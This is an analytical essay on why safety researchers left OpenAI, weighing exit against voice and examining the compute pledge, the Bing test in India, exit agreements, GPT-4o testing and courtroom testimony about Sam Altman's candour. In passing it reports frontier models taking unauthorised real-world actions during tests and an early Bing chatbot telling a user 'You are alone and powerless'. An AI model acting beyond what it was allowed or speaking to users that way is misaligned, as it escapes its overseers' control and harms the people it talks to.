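An employee who has lost confidence in her company's leaders can leave, or stay and try to change the company. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that loyalty keeps people trying to change an organisation when they could already have left, and that voice works better when the people complaining could plausibly leave. OpenAI's staff demonstrated this in November 2023, when nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to follow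 Sam Altman to Microsoft. About 30 safety researchers had less leverage because they could not threaten a departure of that size.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to change Google's policies from the inside before he gave up. His complaints were about government contracts, not AGI, but he recorded his attempts in unusual detail. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he first emailed three chief executives within the group about Google's sales to US immigration enforcement and got no reply. He then tried to stop Google from signing any Pentagon deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He gathered about 250 signatures for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee its use, which the head of Google DeepMind passed on to senior policy staff.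 Google signed a deal without the restrictions he wanted, and he left.

Turner had also considered organising a mass resignation but decided that Google "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting". He thought that a few people the company could hardly replace would have more influence, perhaps even Dean alone. If he was right, "I cannot change that from inside" is true of most employees but not of those few, who have the strongest reason to stay and bargain before they leave. Few outsiders can check whether someone who resigned was one of them. Turner's account gives them some evidence, whereas Kokotajlo has said publicly only that he urged Altman to change course and that little came of it.

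Collective voice has had more success recently. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, partly in response to such concerns. The immediate cause was that the companies' models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world during tests, and this may have mattered more. The signatories may have helped to delay some training, but the companies did not change direction, and OpenAI began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August.

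How much an employee can achieve by speaking up depends partly on why she has lost confidence in the leaders. If she doubts their competence, that can be a reason to stay, since leaders who lack ability need capable staff. If she doubts their integrity, she has less hope of changing things, because they may break any promises they make to her. If the problem is incentives, persuading the leaders may achieve little, but so may moving to a competitor, which may have the same incentives.

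### Leike's move to Anthropic

Two weeks after resigning, Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, where he planned to "continue the superalignment mission" (Silicon Republic, *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic*, 2024). His new team would study how to supervise AI whose work people can't easily judge, how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, and how to automate alignment research. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one (*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024).

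Leike's move to a rival fits his complaints about OpenAI's priorities and his team's shortage of computing power, since another company could do better on both. Taking the same job there would have made little sense if he had believed that competition corrupts the leaders of any frontier AI company. We can't tell from the move whether he distrusted Altman personally.

Lazzaro also thought such moves could put pressure on companies, because talented people who think their employer is on a dangerous path will go elsewhere. Hirschman described exit in much the same way, as a loss from which managers learn that something is wrong. But managers can misread the loss or decide they can accept it. A researcher who joins a rival also strengthens another company in the AI race. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, was founded by a group that left OpenAI because, according to Lazzaro, they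 worried it was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". In the post that Nolan quoted, he said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to behave worse. Moving from one frontier company to another had not solved the problem for him. He also had a simpler case for leaving than an alignment researcher does, because his own work helped make models that he thought the companies were developing too fast.

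### Who is left inside?

The most serious objection to leaving is that it removes the people a careless company most needs. Hirschman observed that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained loudest. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost nearly half its AGI safety staff within months. People who worry less about safety may fill those jobs, and public criticism from former staff may deter cautious applicants.

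Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. If so, every cautious person who leaves makes caution look a little less reasonable to those who remain. Some of his friends stayed at OpenAI to work on AGI safety, and some members of the old Superalignment team found similar projects on other teams.

People can work at a company without having much influence there. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and if he was right, they were protecting the public less than one would expect from their numbers. Leaving also lets people speak more freely. Kokotajlo and Saunders could address legislators as critics, which would have been difficult for employees. Hirschman's choice between exit and voice is less sharp here than for a dissatisfied customer, because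 someone who leaves an AI company still has to live with what it builds, and so has a reason to keep complaining from outside.

Anthropic is a rough test of the objection because it has many cautious people. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If employees who understood the danger were enough to stop a company racing, Anthropic should have stopped, though it might have raced less carefully without them.

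Both men stayed in their jobs. In the posts that Nolan quoted, neither said he had lost confidence in Anthropic's leaders, and a person can think AI is extremely dangerous without losing that confidence. Their example also shows that some employees can criticise their own company in public without resigning, which weakens the case for leaving in order to speak out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He believed, with less confidence than he would have liked, that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. But he based his decision on whether his own work there would do good, and he thought careful people could do good even at companies that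 were harmful overall.

This directly challenges the argument for leaving, because it means that distrust of a company doesn't settle whether to work there. The challenge is more convincing for someone with an unusual role than for someone the company could easily replace. Carlsmith also accepted that his presence might make Anthropic look safer than it is, that his salary and colleagues might change his views, and that he would be adding to a concentration of safety researchers in one company. Leike's move also added to that concentration and left OpenAI with one fewer safety researcher.

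Hirschman described a trap for people who stay in an organisation to prevent the worst. The more harm the organisation threatens to do, the more important it seems to stay. Kokotajlo may have felt some of this. He had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis and told Goldman that "in retrospect, I should have just done it". Carlsmith tried to protect himself by saying beforehand what would make him leave. He would count it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write publicly as he wanted, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave easily. He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

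## Which specific acts did they point to?

Carlsmith said in advance what would make him leave Anthropic. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 didn't publish anything similar, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from the acts they complained about later. This can mislead, because someone who leaves in February and testifies in September will naturally use the best examples she has in September, and some of those may date from after she decided to leave.

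An act can have caused a resignation only if the person knew about it before deciding to leave. Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, Kokotajlo on 12 April, and Leike and Krueger on 14 May, but they may have decided some time earlier.

An act that came after a resignation may still show that the person who resigned was right. In one way it is better evidence than an earlier act, because nobody could have shaped the forecast to fit it. But a person who has publicly called a company irresponsible will also tend to notice bad news about it and overlook the good. Knowing about an act before resigning proves little by itself, since an employee can know about it for two years and then resign over something else.

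### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team should be the easiest act to check because it contains a number, but on 5 July 2023 OpenAI worded it in two ways on the same page. At the top, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate the 20 per cent "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

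The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 supply of computing power, though it is easy to misread it as a fifth of everything the company would go on to acquire. If the supply doubled every year after that, the pledged amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a twentieth after two.

It is harder to say how much computing power the team should have received by when. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of his sources said it could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or even 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

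Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year. By the time the company dissolved the team after ten months, it would have owed very different amounts.

| Reading of the pledge | Units per year | Units over four years | Units due in the first ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2, then 14–17 | 20 | 0.8–1.7 |

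According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 supply, the team received between 0.8 and 1.7 units, which is at most a tenth of what OpenAI owed on the first reading and at most two-fifths on the second.

On the third reading, OpenAI was exactly on schedule, but it would have had to deliver 14 to 17 units in the year starting July 2026. It closed the team more than two years before that year began.

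The magazine's figure might instead be a share of everything OpenAI was running at the time. If the supply had doubled since the pledge, 2 per cent of it would equal 4 per cent of the original supply a year, not far short of 5 per cent. The age of the hardware makes this generous interpretation less likely, since older chips generally do less work. OpenAI's usage records would show which interpretation is correct.

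Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team, which had about 25 members when it closed. All of them said the team never got close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 supply. That alone doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because on the 5 per cent reading only about 4 units were due by the time the team closed.

The refusals to give the team extra compute are more damaging. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could apply for "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior staff routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total was far below the promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. A company that planned to deliver most of the compute late might refuse early requests while chips were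 scarce, but it would also have had good reason to tell the team about that plan.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023, because Sutskever stopped working at the office and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. The team may therefore have suffered from the fight over Altman. But a sixth source said the team had faced the shortage from the beginning. If the sixth is right, OpenAI's executives were unwilling to provide what the company had publicly pledged even when Sutskever was there to ask for it.

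Despite this, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment, which they described as 20 per cent of its computing resources for "research on AI safety". According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would continue to uphold the promise. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20 per cent to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced the post.

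This differs from what OpenAI had said the previous July, when it reserved the 20 per cent for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, so Altman could fairly count some work done outside the Superalignment team. But if OpenAI may also count ordinary product testing and abuse monitoring, it could meet the target without devoting anything to aligning superintelligence.

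Leike most clearly knew about the problems with the compute pledge before he resigned, since he wrote about the shortage three days afterward. According to OODA Loop, a member of his team said that refusals to provide compute, among other issues, had pushed several people to leave. Saunders very probably knew too. He managed people on the team until February, and he later told senators that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Kokotajlo worked elsewhere in the company and may have known less.

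### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's own example was the "deployment safety board" that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its main commercial partner. The board was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He told The New York Times, in the story that the NZ Herald reprinted, that in practice such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

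Much of this was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was critical, noting that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper's story and that Microsoft disputed it.

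Microsoft then changed its account. On 8 August Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft had "initially denied" the secret testing "before reversing course", and they referred to its admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. They misattributed a quotation elsewhere in the letter, but for this claim they cited the New York Times story itself. The NZ Herald's copy of that story contains only the denial and is presumably an early version. Kokotajlo was therefore probably right about the unapproved test, though he had only heard about it from others.

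The public had known for some time that Bing was misbehaving in India. Fortune (2023) reported that an early version of the chatbot had told an Indian user named Gupta "You are alone and powerless", months before similar exchanges made news in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. If Microsoft ran both older models and an early GPT-4 there, its spokesperson could have mistakenly denied the claim in good faith.

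It is less clear how much of this counts against OpenAI's leaders, because Microsoft ran the test. OpenAI's share of the blame depends on whether the board learned what had happened and still let the wider release go ahead, which Microsoft's admission doesn't cover. Kokotajlo didn't name an executive who made the decision. The board's records would show who made it, and whether the board really seldom delayed anything. Warren and Trahan asked Altman for a detailed account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and for the level of capability at which the board's approval became necessary.

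The India test happened early enough that it could have contributed to Kokotajlo's resignation. According to the newspaper, he had seen how little the protocols slowed things down before he urged Altman in 2023 to change course. But he stayed at OpenAI for more than a year after Bing's wider release, so the test was probably one reason among several. Saunders may not have known about it.

### The holes in OpenAI's security

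Saunders accused OpenAI of neglecting its internal security. He told senators in September 2024 that for long periods, vulnerabilities "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Even two hundred engineers would have been more than a quarter of OpenAI's staff in late 2023.

This is first-hand testimony, which makes it stronger than Kokotajlo's account of the India test, but it comes from only one man. He gave no dates, did not explain what the vulnerabilities were, and did not say that anybody had exploited them. A former employee speaking in public has good reasons to leave out such details. Logs of who could reach the model files and records of when OpenAI closed the gaps would confirm or refute his account, but the company holds them. Leike had also listed security among the subjects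 OpenAI was neglecting, which supports the account in a general way.

In May, four months before Saunders testified, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed "world-class security". They were stating a goal, which is compatible with everything he described.

Fast-growing companies often give engineers wide access to save time, then tighten the rules later. Even if Saunders was right about the facts, whether this was reckless depends on what could be stolen. The theft of GPT-4 would have been expensive for OpenAI but probably not a disaster for anyone else. Saunders was worried about AGI, which he said would be a valuable target for foreign adversaries, and he took the company's habits with GPT-4 as a sign of how it would guard something far more dangerous. OpenAI could reply that it would spend more on security once it had more to protect. Saunders expected such an answer ("OpenAI will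 say that they are improving") and doubted that the improvements would be ready in time.

Saunders was describing his time at the company, so the claim concerns events before he resigned. But he didn't give it as his reason for resigning.

### Signing away the right to criticise

The exit agreements are the best documented of these acts, and OpenAI has apologised for them. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", over time. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In a passage that Willison quotes, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

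Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the apology and parts of Piper's second story, published four days later.

Piper had obtained company documents for that story, including incorporation papers for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. According to Business Insider, she found several passages in them that gave the company near-arbitrary power over the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* added that Kwon and Diane Yoon, a former head of personnel, had reportedly also signed provisions of this kind. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap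 had reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement.

Altman's signature on the incorporation papers is limited evidence of what he knew, because chief executives don't always read such papers closely before signing them. Even if he knew about the power in the papers, he could have been unaware of the letter that threatened to use it.

Kwon's position is more awkward. In a message to staff that Hasnain quotes from Vox, he said that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". Yet he had signed a separation letter that plainly told anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

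OpenAI also pressured people who hesitated to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer. One former employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice. The company then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Someone at OpenAI must have come up with this second threat, so the threats can't all have come from a forgotten old clause.

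OpenAI quickly removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and began releasing former employees from them. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". By the end of July, Kwon had told senators that OpenAI had voided the clauses for all current and former staff.

After the apology, people still disputed how much Altman knew and whether the agreements were legal. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements had broken federal law. According to Warren and Trahan's summary of the complaint, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission. The agreements also required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential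 information to federal authorities, and to waive payments that Congress had created to reward such reports.

None of this can have caused anyone to resign. Employees learned of the agreement only when they were leaving, and colleagues who had already signed it were not allowed to warn them. Kokotajlo had decided to quit before he had to choose between signing and risking his equity. Leike and Krueger resigned a few days before Piper's first story.

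The agreements affected what the public heard. Piper thought they explained why almost no former OpenAI employees were talking about the resignations. The silence of people who left earlier therefore may not mean that they were content.

### Was the testing of GPT-4o rushed?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new version of its main model, on 13 May 2024. Two months later Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe*, cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush tests under a new protocol. The protocol was meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model teaching people to build biological weapons. The company's leaders had already set the launch date, and The Decoder reported that the team had one week for the tests. Warren and Trahan quote a former employee from the same newspaper investigation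 who called the work "rushed and not very solid".

OpenAI admitted that the schedule was tight but disputed the rest. Its representative said the testing team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the results were worrying, OpenAI would release an older version of the model that had already been tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks so it could start as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the advisers who would review the results.

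With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have acted on a bad result and still kept its launch date. But this fallback plan would have helped only if the tests found the problem, and the critics complained that a hurried test may miss things. Rehearsals reduce that risk by saving setup time, but they don't give the team more time to follow up an odd result from the finished model.

The hurry may also have been harmless. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's managers might think people exaggerate the dangers of current AI. In 2019 the company called an earlier model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release. Two students matched its performance within months, and GPT-2 now looks weak. A manager who remembers this might reasonably spend only a week testing a model that is somewhat better than the last. But managers need the tests to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to require more than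 a week.

The date test gives different results for different people. Saunders and Kokotajlo had both left before the tests began, so they can cite the episode only as confirmation. Saunders told senators that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", which suggests he had other cases in mind, but he didn't describe them. To show why rigorous testing matters, he mentioned a newer model, o1, which could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI announced o1 seven months after he left.

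Leike and Krueger were still at OpenAI while the team prepared and ran the tests, and they resigned the day after the launch. Warren and Trahan presented Leike's resignation as a consequence of the release. The timing is consistent with that, but Leike wrote of a disagreement that had gone on "for quite some time". Neither he nor Krueger mentioned GPT-4o in their statements that month.

### Opposing the California bill

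OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, but its reasons are disputed. Saunders and Kokotajlo accused it of bad faith, a charge that depends on what Altman had asked for earlier.

In written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, which Warren and Trahan quote, Altman called it vital that AI companies follow safety rules, including internal and external testing before a model's release and publication of the results. The bill's requirement to publish safety protocols was close to this, so the two men have a fair case on substance. OpenAI says it prefers a federal law, and one test of that is whether it would accept the same requirements in a federal bill.

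The dispute over the bill came at least three months after all four resignations, so it could not have been a reason for any of them. It is more useful as a check on Kokotajlo's forecast. People who share his view of the bill can count OpenAI's opposition as an early sign that he was right, but those who think state laws are a poor way to regulate AI will learn nothing from it about the company's leaders.

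### Better evidence for the later acts

Nobody denies that OpenAI used the exit agreements or opposed the bill, but both came too late to explain why anyone left. The acts that could explain the departures are harder to prove. The complaint about computing power relies on anonymous sources, the one about the India test on a second-hand report that Microsoft later partly confirmed, and the one about security holes on a single witness. The exit agreements, however shocking, don't prove these earlier complaints, because a company can bully the people who leave it and still give its researchers all the computing power it promised.

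In Kokotajlo's case, few known acts meet the standard. They are the India test, Altman's failure to act on Kokotajlo's advice in 2023, and the removal that November of the directors who had accused Altman of a lack of candour. Kokotajlo gave the directors' removal the most weight. Either he knew of other things he was not free to describe, or his judgment rested less on specific acts than on how he thought power at the company had shifted.

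| Act | Date | Evidence | Reply | Date test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute for the Superalignment team | July 2023 to May 2024 | About six anonymous sources (Kahn); 1–2% figure from The New Yorker | No comment at first; OpenAI later said it would uphold the pledge, and Altman applied it to all safety work | Passes for Leike, very probably for Saunders; unclear for Kokotajlo |
| GPT-4 tested in Bing in India without approval | 2022 | Kokotajlo, second-hand; Microsoft's later admission, according to Warren and Trahan | Microsoft denied it, then reversed | Passes for Kokotajlo; unclear for Saunders |
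| Holes in internal security | Before February 2024, no exact dates | Saunders, first-hand | Only a general aim of "world-class security", stated earlier | Passes for Saunders |
| Exit agreements that threatened vested equity | From 2019 to May 2024 | Company documents that Vox published | Apology; Altman said he had not known; OpenAI dropped the clauses | Fails for all four |
| Hurried testing of GPT-4o | April and May 2024 | Three anonymous sources and a former employee | Tight schedule, but with a fallback plan and executives' support | Fails for Saunders and Kokotajlo; possible for Leike and Krueger |
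| Opposition to SB 1047 | August 2024 | OpenAI's public position | Regulation should be federal | Fails for all four |

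## How far does the case rest on Sam Altman's character?

Kokotajlo gave more weight to the removal of the directors who had accused Altman of a lack of candour than to any other event before he left. If those directors were right, OpenAI kept a chief executive who had misled his board and lost the members who objected, but if they were wrong, the company reversed a bad decision to fire him.

When the resignations began, outsiders had little evidence by which to judge Altman. The board had accused him of not being "consistently candid" but had given no examples. Most of the evidence became public much later, largely because Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

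### What colleagues said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charitable mission he had helped to fund. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and ran for three weeks. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. This testimony deserves more weight than interviews or posts because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, and both sides can question them.

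Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. In testimony that the jury watched on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the company to skip certain safety protocols, which she understood to be untrue. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

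The protocols Murati meant were probably those for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. She and Altman seem to have disagreed about whether the model had to go before the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Messages between Altman and Jason Kwon, who was handling legal matters, could show what the lawyers had said. Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but only second-hand evidence of whether it was false, unless she asked the lawyers herself.

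She still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. When the board removed him, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. She has since co-founded an AI company and may gain if OpenAI's reputation suffers, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. But a witness who wanted only to damage Altman would be unlikely to have volunteered that she had wanted him back.

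Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, also testified by video. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley blamed repeated crises on Altman's behaviour and spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Her phrase "toxic culture of lying" reached the headlines, as in Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

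Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is far from neutral, but board minutes and emails from late 2022 could easily confirm or refute her account. Keeping quiet about a product launch is a failure of candour, which is what the board had accused Altman of, though it isn't a lie.

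Altman said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree with it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

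He also conceded that he had at times in his life not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This shouldn't count against him, because nobody could honestly have said anything else. His general denial doesn't help him much either, because he would have made it whether or not he was honest. He also had more to lose from the trial than anyone, with his job at stake and the company preparing to sell shares to the public.

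Sutskever testified on 11 May that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he included the creation of safe AGI among those goals. Of the four, he linked Altman's honesty to AGI most directly. He runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, which gains when OpenAI is in trouble, but he also told the court that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which would lose value. It is therefore hard to explain his testimony by money alone.

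### What the court decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk had also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, but both men stayed in them.

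The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* explained that the jurors never reached the merits of the case. The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman had lied to Murati, the directors or anyone else, and OpenAI's victory neither clears him of dishonesty nor confirms the testimony against him. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled the question, because the jurors could have decided whether OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust without deciding what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

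### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had written down his accusations in 2023, in a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors. It begins with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and sets them against one another. In a deposition (a sworn interview before trial) on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

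Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, but his testimony makes such a long investigation seem less likely.

The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed before anyone was thinking of Musk's lawsuit. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because he had checked little of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked Kwon what Kwon told Altman about the safety board. He also repeated a story that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he didn't ask Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, according to Tech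 Brew.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he didn't know, though he had thought he knew when he wrote the memo. He said no new fact had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did have some firsthand knowledge for his accusation that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have lied, changed his mind between two conversations, or been unable to disappoint either man.

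The four witnesses' accounts are weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. Murati supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, and Toner said the board's decision started when Sutskever confided in her. If Murati misjudged Altman, some of the others probably made the same mistake because of her. But Toner and McCauley didn't depend on her entirely, since they had dealt with Altman at board level for years.

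A message from September 2017 is more helpful because it predates all of this. While the founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgments during the negotiations. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wondered how it fitted with his political goals. Altman explained at the trial that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Both men kept working with him for years, and Brockman still does, so either he reassured them or they decided to continue despite their doubts.

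Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest he held through another company in which he had invested. Both the testimony and the holding are on record, but it is still unclear whether he misled the senators by leaving the holding out. That probably depends on its size and on whether he had it in mind. Separately, he told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts involving companies he part-owns that do business with OpenAI, and that he had stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

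### The law firm's review

OpenAI's main answer to the old board has been the WilmerHale review. According to the company's March 2024 announcement, the firm found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or finances. The firm also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him.

This conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal, and two sides can lose trust in each other whether or not either has lied. The finding about safety also doesn't contradict Murati, because the directors could have thought GPT-4 Turbo harmless and still minded that Altman had misreported whether it needed a review.

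Tech Brew noted in its summary of The New Yorker's investigation that the firm produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed the evidence. Altman had also made his return conditional on the old directors leaving and being replaced by people who "would work with me". Two of the replacements, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt their independence but had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

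### Amodei's departure in 2020

Dario Amodei came to distrust Altman years before the resignations of 2024. He had led safety work at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI employees, becoming its chief executive. The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of notes he had taken at OpenAI. In a passage that Tech Brew quotes, he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." None of the people who resigned has made the claim about Altman's character more plainly, and Amodei formed his view without Murati's screenshots.

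One of Amodei's grievances concerned the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI, and to help it. He had argued for this clause, and keeping it was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a project. If he was right, OpenAI's best-known safety promise had needed Microsoft's consent for most of its existence. The investment agreement would show whether the veto existed, but not whether Altman hid it from Amodei or thought it unimportant.

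Ronan Farrow, one of the reporters on the investigation, described a more personal incident in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an executive, into a room and accused them of working against him. He named another executive as his source. That executive came in and denied having said it, and Altman then denied having named that person as his source. The story comes from somebody who was present. If the story is accurate, a change of mind can't explain Altman's denial, because everything happened in one meeting.

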